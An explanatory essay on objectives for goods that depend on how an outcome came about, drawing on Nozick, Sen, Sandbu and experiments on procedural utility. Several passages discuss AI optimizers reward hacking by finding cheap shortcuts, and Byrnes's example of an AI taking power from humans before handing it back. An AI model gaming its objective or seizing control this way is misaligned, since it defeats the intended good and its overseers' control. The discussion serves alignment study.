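# Objectives for goods that depend on how an outcome came about

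## What an end-state objective is and which goods it can miss

An objective is a rule for scoring results, so that a person, an institution or a machine can choose the action with the best score. Many objectives depend only on how things stand at the end, such as a firm's profit at the end of the year or the number of patients still alive. Some goods, such as a university degree, do not fit this form because they depend on how the result came about. Suppose Anna and Ben hold the same degree from the same university, with identical entries in the register. Anna attended the courses and passed the examinations, while Ben paid an official to make the entry.

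Anna knows the subject and Ben does not, which is a difference in how things stand at the end. When a missing good depends on such a difference, as it often does, a fuller description of the end state repairs the objective. But if Ben later reads the textbooks until he knows as much as Anna, she has still earned her degree and he still has not. Two cases like these, which end in the same condition although only one contains the good, form a matched pair. Strictly, Ben's payment will have left traces, at least in his memory, and someone could write an objective around them. But Ben could then forge those traces, just as he could forge a transcript without passing the examination.

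### States, histories and causal models

A few definitions make the problem exact. A state, s, describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. An action, a, is what the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing) does at that moment. A history, h, is the full sequence

h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

and the end state is its last entry, s_T. Technical papers often call the full sequence a trajectory. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, does so, and keeps "history" for the part that the agent has observed.

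An end-state objective is a function U(s_T) of the end state alone. For example, it might give 1 if a person's name is in the register and 0 if not. A utility over histories is a function U(h) of the whole sequence, which might give 1 only if the name is in the register and its owner passed the examinations beforehand. Every end-state objective is also a utility over histories that depends only on the last entry. But not every utility over histories is an end-state objective, because an end-state objective must give the same value U(s) to any two histories that end in the same state s.

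A utility function over histories can give any one history a score of 1 and every other history 0. An agent that lives out the chosen history then maximizes its utility perfectly. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with maximizing some utility function, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, crediting the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, over and over. He is wasting money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is buying cheap entertainment. So the existence of some U(h) that separates Anna from Ben tells us little. The important questions are whether anyone can write that function down and what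 an agent will do to score well on it.

U(h) is hard to write down partly because there are so many histories. With two actions available at each step, a task of twenty steps has more than a million possible sequences of actions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt for this reason that general history-based rewards are reasonable for a machine to learn from. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and argue that none combines the greatest expressive power with easy optimization. Arbitrary functions of trajectories are highly expressive but generally intractable to optimize. In practice, then, a usable U(h) depends on only a few features of the history.

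Some goods depend on more than the actual history. For example, whether a drug harmed a patient depends on what would have happened to that patient without it. Answering this requires a causal model, M, a set of mechanisms that determine each variable from its causes. The model lets us replace one mechanism, leave the others unchanged and work out the result. This differs from updating on an observation. Seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but as Levine notes, making smoke with a smoke machine need not. A counterfactual-sensitive specification takes the model as an extra input, U(h; M). In the degree example, it might give 1 only if the candidate's name is in the register and would not have been there if the candidate had failed.

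Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show with a medical example what the causal model adds. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. The recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for the mild drug and 0.8 for the harsh one, so an objective that counts recoveries is indifferent between them. Doctors are not. Half of the patients whom the harsh drug kills would have lived with no treatment, which makes one patient in ten overall. The mild drug kills nobody. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

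V = U − λ × harm

Harm here is the expected amount by which the patient would have been better off under some default action, with cases where the patient would not have been better off counted as zero. λ sets how much weight harm gets. With no treatment as the default and λ = 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the harsh drug 0.7.

A full record of what happened to each patient would not be enough to measure harm, because two patients may take the harsh drug and die of it in exactly the same way, though only one of them would have survived untreated. The method also requires someone to supply the causal model and choose the default to compare against. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the natural default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision, so the same death can count as more or less harm depending on the comparison.

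### Optimizers and cheap routes

An optimizer is anything that searches for options with a high score. It can be a planning program, or a student with a scholarship at stake. For AI agents, the dominant training method is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

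r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An outcome reward depends on the final result alone, while a process reward goes to individual steps on the way. In the standard form, called Markov reward, each number depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state).

Suppose an optimizer with an end-state objective can reach the same end state by several routes. All of them score the same, so they differ only in how much money, time or effort they take. Because the honest routes are a subset of all the routes, the route that takes the fewest resources never takes more than the most economical honest one, and it takes fewer whenever cheating saves anything. Cheating to get a degree saves a great deal, because it skips the years of work that give the degree its value.

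A shortcut is behaviour that scores well without producing the intended good. A weak optimizer may never find one. A university that judged its students by the register alone would have little trouble as long as no student thought of bribery, and its staff might conclude that the objective was sound. A stronger optimizer finds more ways to score well, including the one that nobody considered when writing the rule. When a trained system finds a shortcut, researchers call it reward hacking.

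Some shortcuts come from measuring the end state badly rather than from ignoring history. Levine describes a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit users but measure its success by the time users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or misinformed can score well because it holds their attention. A better measurement of users' welfare would at least help here, because the damage is part of the end state, whereas no better measurement of the end state would help in Anna and Ben's case.

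An example from AI safety is similar to the degree example but has much higher stakes. Byrnes contrasts two instructions to a powerful AI system, that humans should "ultimately wind up in control" and that they should remain in control. The system could satisfy the first by taking power from people now and handing it back much later. The second rules this out because it covers the whole period. Byrnes proposes an AI that scores plans partly by how well they fit the idea of humans remaining in control. A commenter objected that the proposal is too abstract to assess until someone expresses that idea mathematically for at least a toy world. Byrnes grants that it is a hard and open question how an AI would learn the concept and apply it in strange situations.

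### Nozick on how holdings came about

Nozick (1974) made an argument of this kind in political philosophy decades earlier. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he divides theories of economic justice by the information they use. Under end-result principles (which he also calls end-state principles), the justice of a distribution depends on who ends up with what. Under historical principles, people's past actions and circumstances can entitle them to different things, so one distribution can be more just than another with the same profile.

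The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with three possible distributions of income among three people.

| Distribution | A | B | C | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | B and C exploit A as a slave for one week a month |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | B holds A as a slave, with C as overseer |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | A is entirely free |

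A principle of maximizing total income selects D2. A principle of equality selects D1, as does John Rawls's principle of choosing the distribution where the lowest income is highest. None of these principles selects the only distribution without slavery, because the income figures they use don't show whether anyone is enslaved.

Nozick's own theory has three principles, which cover acquiring things that nobody owns, transferring holdings, and rectifying past wrongs. A holding is just if it arose by legitimate steps from a just starting point. It is not enough that it could have arisen that way. A thief's victims could have chosen to give him their money, but that does not entitle him to it.

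Considering a longer series of distributions does not help either. For Nozick, someone who gives a person more now because that person had less last year is still applying an end-result principle, since a series of snapshots does not show whether money moved by gift or by theft. This is one reason to include actions as well as states in the definition of a history. Rectifying an injustice also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, as Nozick says, and making that estimate requires something like a causal model.

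The best-known part of the chapter is an example about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Nozick supposes that society has adopted whatever distribution the reader thinks most just. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket. Over the season a million people gladly pay it, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The new distribution no longer fits the pattern the reader favoured. Yet the spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and everybody else still has what they had before. Nozick argues that if the new distribution is unjust, it is hard to say at which step the injustice came in.

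Rawls replied that his principle applies to the basic institutions of a society and not to each day's holdings. Taxes are foreseeable, and people earn their income knowing that some of it will go to others, so Chamberlain never had a claim to the full sum before tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers on Nozick's behalf that tastes and opportunities change unpredictably, so the rules will also have to change unpredictably to keep serving the same aim. The dispute about taxation remains open, but both sides appeal to the terms on which Chamberlain got his money. People on the political left can also care about history. Nozick points out that a traditional socialist, who thinks workers have earned the product of their labour, would not be satisfied by a distribution in which the shares were the right size but went to the wrong people.

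The philosopher G. A. Cohen objects to Nozick with the example of a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour does not own the pin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers this a misreading, because Nozick requires steps that confer a title, not merely blameless ones. It concedes, however, that Nozick never specifies which steps those are. Anyone who writes a utility function over histories has to fill this gap, since the function needs a list of the steps that count.

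### Process as a means and process as part of the good

Objectives should not always include the process, because a process often matters only for what it leads to, and scoring it in those cases does harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

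They then show how much harm a small confusion can do. An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth nothing. Occasionally it can enter an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step, and then move on to a goal worth a large amount M before returning to the common state. If M is 100 and the agent can leave the common state once in a hundred tries, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or nearly 1 per step. But if the designer mistakenly rewards the intermediate state with M/20, which is 5, the agent can collect 5 per step by staying there forever, compared with about 1 per step for completing the cycle. So it stays, and by the true measure it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

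*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a milder case. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours sets the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If improvement is rewarded and getting slower carries no penalty, the best policy is to improve, slip back and improve again without end. The known remedy is to penalize slipping back by exactly as much as improvement is rewarded. Leaving aside the discount γ, if Φ(s) measures the runner's form in state s, each day's bonus is Φ(today) − Φ(yesterday). Over the whole period the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so slipping back and then regaining the same form adds nothing to the total.

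That remedy works because it makes the route irrelevant to the total. This suits training runs, which are a means to the marathon, but it would be useless for a degree, because Anna and Ben can begin and end in the same states and would then collect the same total. One can tell the two kinds of process apart by imagining the same end without the process. If a pill gave Alice the same health, and health was all she wanted from vegetables, she would lose nothing by skipping them. If Ben's textbooks give him the same knowledge as Anna, he still has not earned the degree. Many processes are both a means to an end and part of the good itself. Anna's studies taught her the subject, and doing them is also what earning the degree consists in.

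### Two questions for any objective

Anyone who proposes an objective for a good of this sort should be able to say whether it distinguishes between the two cases in the matched pair, and which behaviour would score well with the least effort. An objective can pass the first test and still be badly easy to exploit, because an optimizer is not limited to the two cases that the designer had in mind. It can, for instance, stage a history with the features that earn a score, such as by creating an obstacle in order to overcome it.

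In the degree example, an objective that requires only a name in the register scores Anna and Ben the same, and the easiest way to meet it is a bribe. Requiring passed examinations as well separates them, but the easiest way to score well is then to enrol at a university that fails nobody. That university can be excluded by also requiring that the name would have been missing if the candidate's answers had been poor. A candidate could still pay someone else to write the answers, because the entry in the register would still depend on how good the answers are.

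## A race won fairly or by cheating

Two athletes win the same marathon in different years. One ran the whole course, while the other rode part of the way in a friend's car and was never found out. Both have a gold medal and a line in the record book, so an end-state objective based on medals and records scores them the same. Nozick contrasted theories based on history with theories based on results. The economist Amartya Sen thinks the two can be combined if the history counts as part of the result.

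In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguishes culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is what this discussion has called an end state. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process, such as what people did, who made the choice and what else they could have chosen. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen gives the example of a presidential candidate who wants not just to win but "to win the election fairly". The same book also contrasts people who die in a famine that nobody could have prevented with people whom someone deliberately starves to death, even though the number of deaths may be the same.

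It can also matter who does the killing. In the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*, the warrior Arjuna hesitates to lead a battle in which many people will die, and his adviser Krishna tells him to do his duty whatever the consequences. Sen points out that Arjuna also worries that he himself will do much of the killing, often of relatives he loves, though readers often take the exchange as a debate between duty and consequences. A comprehensive outcome would include who did the killing, which a list of the dead would leave out.

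Economists have disagreed about whether someone who cares how an outcome came about still judges actions by their consequences. Kotaro Suzumura classed Sen's theory of well-being as consequentialist in 2000 but as non-consequentialist in a later paper. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, traces much of the confusion to the word "outcome". Narrow consequentialism considers only culmination outcomes, which are the end results, while broad consequentialism considers comprehensive outcomes, which also include how those results came about. Sen's theory is compatible only with the broad kind, though Sen himself has little interest in whether it is called consequentialist.

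### The garden chair and the last mango

Sen's best-known example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she takes a less comfortable one when she chooses for herself. Her preference between the chairs depends on who chooses, which Sen calls chooser dependence.

A preference can also depend on what else is available, which Sen calls menu dependence. Suppose a guest likes mangoes more than apples. He takes a mango from a bowl with two mangoes and two apples, but if the bowl has one mango and two apples, he takes an apple because he does not want to take the last mango. If someone insisted he have it, he would happily eat it.

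This behaviour breaks a standard rule of consistent choice called contraction consistency. If someone picks an option from a menu, and the menu then shrinks but still includes that option, he should still pick it. The second bowl lacks only a mango that the guest didn't take, yet he switches from a mango to an apple.

Menus matter for several reasons, and not all of them concern process. Sen imagines someone who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but who goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something from the extra option about his host and what the visit would be like, and an end-state objective could take account of that. Fasting is different because a person can fast only if she could have eaten. As Qizilbash notes, Sen's theory distinguishes a person who is undernourished because she is on hunger strike from one who is starving and has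 no choice. Their bodies may be in the same condition, but only the first had the option to eat.

Sen gives four possible explanations for why the guest leaves the comfortable chair alone. She may want a reputation for being considerate because it will benefit her later. She may think it morally wrong to grab the best seat. The act of choosing may affect her well-being directly, for instance because she dislikes the looks she would get as she hurried towards the chair. Or she may be following a convention of good manners, without thinking about morality or her own advantage.

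The process is merely instrumental only in the first explanation. A guest who cares about her reputation gives up some comfort today for better treatment later, so an end-state objective can explain her behaviour if the end state is late enough to include that treatment. In the other three, how she gets the chair matters in itself, either to her or under the rule she follows. The explanations also predict different behaviour. If the other guests were all indoors, the guest who cares about her reputation and the one who dislikes being stared at would both take the chair, but the one who thinks it wrong might still leave it for somebody else.

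Sen describes another way to produce the same choices. The guest can keep a fixed ranking of fruit, cross off whatever a self-imposed rule forbids, such as the last mango, and choose what he likes best from the rest. Sen shows that a suitable menu-dependent ranking reproduces the choices made this way. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether the guest dislikes taking the last mango or is obeying a rule against it.

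### Results paired with processes

Martin Sandbu, in *Valuing Processes* (2007), builds the process into the formal theory. A person ranks pairs (x, a), where x is a result and a is the process that produced it (a whole process here, rather than a single action). For the marathon there are two results and two processes, which makes four pairs:

(win, fair), (win, cheat), (lose, fair), (lose, cheat)

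A person is process-indifferent if, for every result x and any two processes a and b, she finds (x, a) and (x, b) equally good. This is the assumption behind an end-state objective. Process-separability is weaker, requiring only that if (x, a) is at least as good as (y, a) for one process a, then (x, b) is at least as good as (y, b) for every other process b. A person with separable preferences can care a great deal about how things happen, but she ranks the results the same way whichever process is held fixed.

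Process-indifference implies process-separability if a person's preferences are transitive, meaning that if she finds one thing at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third. Suppose she finds (x, a) at least as good as (y, a). If she is process-indifferent, she finds (x, b) exactly as good as (x, a), and (y, b) exactly as good as (y, a). By transitivity, she then finds (x, b) at least as good as (y, b).

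The reverse does not hold, and a runner who would like to win fairly shows why. Her ranking, from best to worst, is

(win, fair), (win, cheat), (lose, fair), (lose, cheat)

She prefers winning to losing if she runs fairly, and also if she cheats, so her preferences are separable. But she is not process-indifferent, because she prefers a fair win to a dishonest one. A stricter runner, who would rather lose fairly than win by cheating, swaps the middle two:

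(win, fair), (lose, fair), (win, cheat), (lose, cheat)

His preferences are separable too, since he also prefers winning to losing under either process.

No function of the result alone can represent either ranking. Such a function has only two values, f(win) and f(lose), so it gives a fair win and a dishonest win the same score, while both runners strictly prefer the fair one. If f(win) is greater than f(lose), the function correctly ranks both of the first runner's wins above both of her losses, and its only error is to tie the fair and dishonest versions of each result. The stricter runner prefers (win, fair) to (lose, fair), which requires f(win) to be greater than f(lose), but he also prefers (lose, fair) to (win, cheat), which requires the opposite, so any such function misrepresents at least one of these preferences.

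A utility function on pairs can represent both runners' preferences. Winning adds 2 and running fairly adds 1 for the first runner, and these values are swapped for the second.

| Result and process | First runner | Stricter runner |
|---|---|---|
| Win, fair | 3 | 3 |
| Win, cheat | 2 | 1 |
| Lose, fair | 1 | 2 |
| Lose, cheat | 0 | 0 |

The difference between them affects their choices when neither can be sure of the result. Suppose the numbers also measure how strongly each runner cares, and that each maximizes the expected score. With a 20% chance of winning fairly and a 90% chance of winning by cheating, the first runner expects 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 from running fairly and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from cheating, so she cheats. If she trains until her chance of winning fairly is 50%, she expects 2 from running fairly, so she stays honest. With these weights, she cheats whenever it raises her chance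 of winning by more than 50 percentage points. The stricter runner gets at least 2 from running fairly and at most 1 from cheating, so he never cheats. Like the guest with a rule about the last mango, he rules out the dishonest options first and then tries to win.

Including the process in an objective therefore doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will respect it. The first runner sincerely prefers to win fairly, but she will still cheat if her chance of winning fairly is small enough.

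### When the ranking of results depends on the process

Sandbu shows that, under certain separability conditions, we can still reason about preferences over outcomes within the larger theory. Both runners want to win, whether they run fairly or cheat. When all the available options involve the same process, we can ignore the process and treat the runners as if they cared only about results.

Some people's preferences aren't separable. Imagine a third runner who also prefers a fair win to a fair loss, but who would rather lose after cheating than win, because a dishonest win takes the medal from somebody who earned it. His ranking is

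(win, fair), (lose, fair), (lose, cheat), (win, cheat)

A utility function on pairs of how he ran and whether he won can represent his preferences, for example with the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0. The function can't add a fixed number of points for winning, because winning makes a fair race better and a dishonest one worse. Whether he prefers winning to losing therefore depends on how he ran. This attitude is not unusual, and people can feel the same way about money. A worker would like to have been paid more, while a repentant thief wishes he had stolen less.

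Even with separable preferences, someone has to decide how much weight to give the process relative to other things. Qizilbash adapts an example of Sen's about life expectancy. Without discrimination, a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71, because women have a biological advantage. With discrimination against women, both can expect 74. The total is 148 years in both cases, so an objective that values the total and equality selects the world with discrimination. Sen's discussion suggests that avoiding discrimination should normally outweigh equality. An objective that also counts discrimination gives that answer only if it puts enough weight on avoiding it.

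### Which rules of consistent choice survive

If a person's ranking of pairs is complete and transitive, the usual rules hold for pairs. Complete means that for any two pairs, she finds one at least as good as the other. If there are finitely many pairs, a utility function can represent the ranking. Contraction consistency also holds, because her favourite stays at the top when options she did not choose are removed.

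The same rules can fail if an observer records only results. Suppose the stricter runner can either win fairly or deliberately lose fairly, and he wins. On another day he can only win by cheating or lose fairly, and he loses. The observer records the menu {win, lose} both times, sees different choices, and concludes that the runner is inconsistent. Recording how each result would come about removes the conflict, because the two menus contained different options. The mango example works the same way if we distinguish taking a mango and leaving another from taking the last one. Critics object that enough redescription of this sort can make any behaviour count as rational.

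The first runner would puzzle this observer less, because she never picks a loss when a win is available. But if she is certain to win either way and still trains for months to win fairly, the observer sees effort that gains her nothing. In economic experiments, people have given up money over how a decision comes about, and under a theory limited to results, that money is wasted.

Sen is most willing to give up completeness, the rule that any two options must be either ranked or judged equally good. A runner might be unable to rank a dishonest win against an honest loss, yet not find them equally good. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* argues that she can still choose rationally by taking a maximal option, which is one that no available option is better than. A best option must also be at least as good as every other. If she can win fairly, that is both the best and the only maximal option.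 If she can only cheat and win or run fairly and lose, neither is best, but both are maximal and she can reasonably take either. Likewise, a donkey that cannot rank two haystacks does better to eat from either than to starve.

But none of these rules defines "fair". Somebody has to list the processes that count, as with Nozick's legitimate steps, and an optimizer has reason to look for the easiest win that the list allows. It could enter a race with no serious competitors or use a drug that nobody has banned yet. A presidential candidate who wants to win fairly, but takes that to mean only breaking no rules, could use a mistake in her strongest rival's paperwork to keep him off the ballot.

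### Voting in a clean and a rigged election

In the cases so far, the process mattered either for what it led to or in its own right. Sandbu argues that people often value processes in a third way, which he calls dependent non-instrumental valuation. A process valued this way has value only because it is a means to some outcome, but that value does not come from helping to bring the outcome about.

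Voting is an example. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding a national election, and the better result is worth £10,000 to her. As a means to that result, her vote is worth a tenth of a penny to her, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling station. (The figure can be far larger if she counts the benefits to millions of other people.) Valuing voting for its own sake may not explain why she votes either, because she should then be just as keen to vote in a country where officials decide the result beforehand, and she may see no point in voting there.

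Her attitude makes sense if voting matters to her as a way of taking part in the decision. Her ballot is connected with the result in the clean election, and she values voting there far more than the tiny chance of changing the result would justify. Voting loses its value for her in the rigged election because that connection is missing.

This is hard to write as an objective. If the process is described as "she put a marked paper in the ballot box", it is the same in both elections, so a utility function on pairs scores them equally whenever the same candidate wins. The description has to include whether different votes would have produced a different winner. As with the patients who die of the harsh drug, even a full history may not show this. Officials may plan to change the count if their candidate loses, but never do it because he wins honestly. Only a causal model can distinguish that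 election from a clean one with the same ballots.

Dependent non-instrumental value can look self-defeating. A voter with one free hour might cast her own ballot even though driving five supporters of her candidate to the polls would do more for the result. If voting matters only because it is a means to good government, her choice seems strange, because she appears to sacrifice that end by choosing a less effective means.

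Sandbu answers that a process can have symbolic and evidential relations to an outcome as well as causal ones. A vote can symbolize the voter's support for a candidate and give her and others evidence that she cares who governs. Both depend on voting being a real way to influence elections. A ballot in a rigged election expresses little, except perhaps obedience to the people who rigged it. But a vote expresses her support equally well however many votes she could have produced by spending the hour differently. So she can consistently prefer voting to driving, even though she would not care about voting if votes had no effect.

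This explains her choice but doesn't show that it is a good one. If her candidate loses by four votes, she may well wish she had driven. She has to weigh the symbolic value of her vote against the result, and someone who cares enough about the result will sometimes give up that symbolic value.

The stricter runner may value fairness in the same way. His reason for running fairly is not to improve his chances, since cheating would improve them more. But if he learned afterwards that the judges had picked the winner before the start, he might feel there had been little point in running fairly, even though the utility function in the table would still give him his 2 points.

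## Paying to decide for oneself

The runners and the voter are invented, and real people may not be like them. Perhaps people like fair procedures only because these tend to produce good results, or because others think well of those who follow them. Reputation would then explain most cases like the guest and the comfortable chair, and we would seldom need Sen's other three explanations. *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) says that earlier research on procedural fairness mostly took this view. For example, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want a say in a procedure so that they can influence its result.

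Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether people value a good process for itself or for its results, because good processes often have good results. Frey and Stutzer mention a finding by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler that people accused of domestic violence reoffended less often when the arresting officers had treated them with respect. Someone who favours respectful policing may therefore care about respect, reoffending or both.

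An experiment can separate these motives by having participants compare procedures that offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Participants stay anonymous, so nobody can earn a reputation. If they still pay to get one procedure rather than the other, neither the payoffs nor reputation can explain why.

### The price of keeping control

It is difficult to hold results fixed when the process is deciding for oneself, because people who decide can usually get themselves better results. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, therefore measured the value of the results separately.

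The experiment has a principal and an agent, roughly like a business owner and a manager. One of them chooses a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort makes success more likely, but whoever decides pays for the effort. The two may prefer different projects. The principal starts with the right to decide and can hand it to the agent.

A principal may keep the right to decide only because she expects to earn more that way. So the experimenters asked each principal how much effort she would choose herself and what was the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the decision. The agent chose an effort without seeing this minimum. If the agent's effort met the minimum, the agent decided; otherwise the principal did. A principal could not make the agent work harder by exaggerating her minimum, so it was in her interest to state it truthfully.

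In an invented example, a principal who keeps control has a 60% chance of 180 points and a 40% chance of 80, after deducting the points she spends on effort. Her average is 140 points. If the agent decides, she gets 160 points when the project succeeds and 100 when it fails, so she would also average 140 if the agent's chance of success were two in three. But she says she will hand over control only if that chance is at least 90%, which would give her an average of 154. She seems willing to give up 14 points on average to stay in charge.

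She might have other reasons, though, such as a taste for risk or concern for what the agent earns. In the second part of the experiment, participants therefore valued the same two lotteries with nothing left to decide. For each lottery, they stated the sure amount they would accept in its place. If the principal in the example names 130 points for the first lottery and 150 for the second, then the right to decide was worth 20 points to her, because she had treated the two options as equal when that right was at stake.

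Most participants answered in this way. On average, they valued the lottery from handing over control about 17% more than the lottery from keeping it. The lotteries' payoffs and chances already include the benefits of using the right, such as being able to pick the better project, so the 17% is a premium for control itself. In Sandbu's notation, the first part compares (x, a) with (y, b), where both the result and the process differ, and the second compares x with y under a single process. No utility function over payoffs alone fits both sets of answers, at any level of risk aversion.

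Some of the premium could reflect confusion, because a principal who wrongly thought that a high minimum would motivate the agent would appear to value control. It is also unclear what kind of control people were paying for, since whoever decides affects both players' earnings. A principal may dislike having her earnings depend on someone else's decision, or she may enjoy having power over someone else's earnings. An objective that protects people's autonomy should give weight to the first motive but little to the second.

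The sums in such experiments are small, so a participant who gives up 17% of them loses little. The founder of a company might not give up 17% of its value to keep running it, though some founders might give up more. Even a founder's willingness to give up more would not show that the founder should stay in charge, especially if employees bore part of the cost.

### Unequal results from a fair draw

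People also respond to processes in which they decide very little. In the standard experiment, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders often reject small offers, although a responder who cared only about her own money would accept any positive amount.

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, used variants of this game to study lotteries. In one version, the proposer could choose between an equal split and an unequal one. In another, the choice was between the unequal split and a lottery that gave each player the same chance of winning the whole sum. Responders treated the unequal offer much the same in both versions, so a fair lottery could replace a fair division as the offer the proposer should have made.

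Their second experiment comes closer to a matched pair. A computer drew the offer at random, and the responder knew the odds. Bolton and colleagues found that responders accepted the same unequal offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when the odds favoured the proposer. Because no person had chosen the offer, a responder who rejected it was giving up her own share to refuse the result of a biased draw, not to punish anyone's greed. None of the fairness models that economists used at the time captured these results.

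But a fair procedure does not make up for every unequal result. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012), in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, review several later experiments in which participants gave some weight to equal chances but did not treat them as a full substitute for equal payoffs. They also describe an exception, an experiment in which Krawczyk gave the members of each four-person group different chances of winning a prize, then asked them to propose a tax to redistribute the winnings. If participants objected to unequal chances, they should have proposed higher taxes when the chances were further apart, but they did not.

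Grimalda and colleagues' own experiment used a lottery to decide who would be the proposer, which is the better position because proposers keep more than 60% of the money on average. The favoured player's chance of becoming proposer was 50%, 80%, 99% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and each participant played 20 rounds. As the chances became more unequal, responders became less willing to accept a given offer, and proposers offered more. Players who cared only about results would not behave differently across treatments, because the game is the same once the roles are assigned. When the favoured player could change from round to round, players tolerated even extreme inequality within a round, because their chances evened out over time.

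Responders with a 1% chance of becoming proposer were significantly more willing to accept a given offer than responders with no chance, and proposers offered them less. Yet a 1% chance is worth very little money. Nozick, whom Grimalda and colleagues quote, thought that certainty has a symbolic value of its own. A responder with no chance is certain to be excluded, so her reaction is understandable. But a 1% chance hardly makes the procedure fair, and an employer who wanted staff to accept poor terms could exploit this reaction by adding a token chance of promotion. If an objective measured a procedure's fairness by how willingly people accept its results, adding a token chance could raise the score while hardly making the procedure fairer.

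People also accept processes other than chance. In earlier experiments, researchers gave the proposer's role to whoever did best in a quiz or similar contest. Proposers then demanded more for themselves, and responders accepted this. Both sides apparently thought the winners had earned their position, much as Anna earned her degree.

### Votes that citizens can cast and foreigners cannot

Frey and Stutzer studied evidence from outside the laboratory, in Switzerland, where citizens vote on laws and public spending as well as in elections. The 26 cantons, or states, differ in how easily citizens can force a vote. Some require few signatures, while others require more or allow less time to collect them. Frey and Stutzer rated each canton's participation rights on a scale from 1 to 6. They compared these ratings with a survey from 1992 to 1994 in which residents rated their satisfaction with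 life on a ten-point scale. Their main analysis covers 6,124 people.

Residents of cantons with strong democratic rights were more satisfied, but this may be because those cantons also have better policies. Frey and Stutzer therefore compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but cannot vote on them.

| Average life satisfaction | Weak participation rights | Strong participation rights | Difference |
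|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Foreign residents | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |

In these raw figures, foreigners do not benefit from stronger rights, though they should if better policies explained the whole effect. The gap between the groups is a quarter of a point wider where rights are stronger, and Frey and Stutzer interpret this difference as procedural utility, which is what people gain from how decisions are made. After adjusting for income, health, age and other characteristics, they attribute about two thirds of the benefit of participation rights to procedure and one third to results.

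The statistical evidence is not strong. The raw difference of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.13, so the data are barely compatible with a true difference of zero. The adjusted estimate is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level in two of the additional analyses.

Frey and Stutzer also compare the effect with that of income. The two are similar in size. Moving from Geneva, which has the weakest rights, to Basel-Landschaft, which has the strongest, raises a citizen's probability of reporting complete satisfaction by about 9.1 percentage points through procedure alone. Moving from the lowest income group to the highest raises it by 6.5 points, and moving from the lowest to the second-highest raises it by 9.3 points.

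The comparison also assumes that citizens and foreigners benefit equally from a canton's policies. Frey and Stutzer defend this by noting that federal law sets nearly all the economic rights of foreigners. But voters could choose policies that suit citizens better without discriminating against anyone, such as funding things that citizens happen to use more. Citizens' extra satisfaction would then come partly from the results of those policies.

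Satisfaction was no higher in cantons where more people voted in national ballots, or in cantons that held more votes of their own. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people value having the right to take part, even if they rarely use it. The option matters even though the person does not take it, as with Sen's hunger striker, who could have eaten. Two citizens who never vote may do the same things all their lives, although only one of them could have forced a referendum.

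A government that wanted to give its citizens this good would therefore be wrong to maximize turnout. The canton of Schaffhausen made voting compulsory and had a turnout of 71%, compared with 40% to 56% in the other cantons, but compulsory voting gave its citizens no more power over decisions. A government scored on formal rights instead could also do well without providing the good, by making referendums easy to call and then ignoring their results.

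### Work done with an AI system

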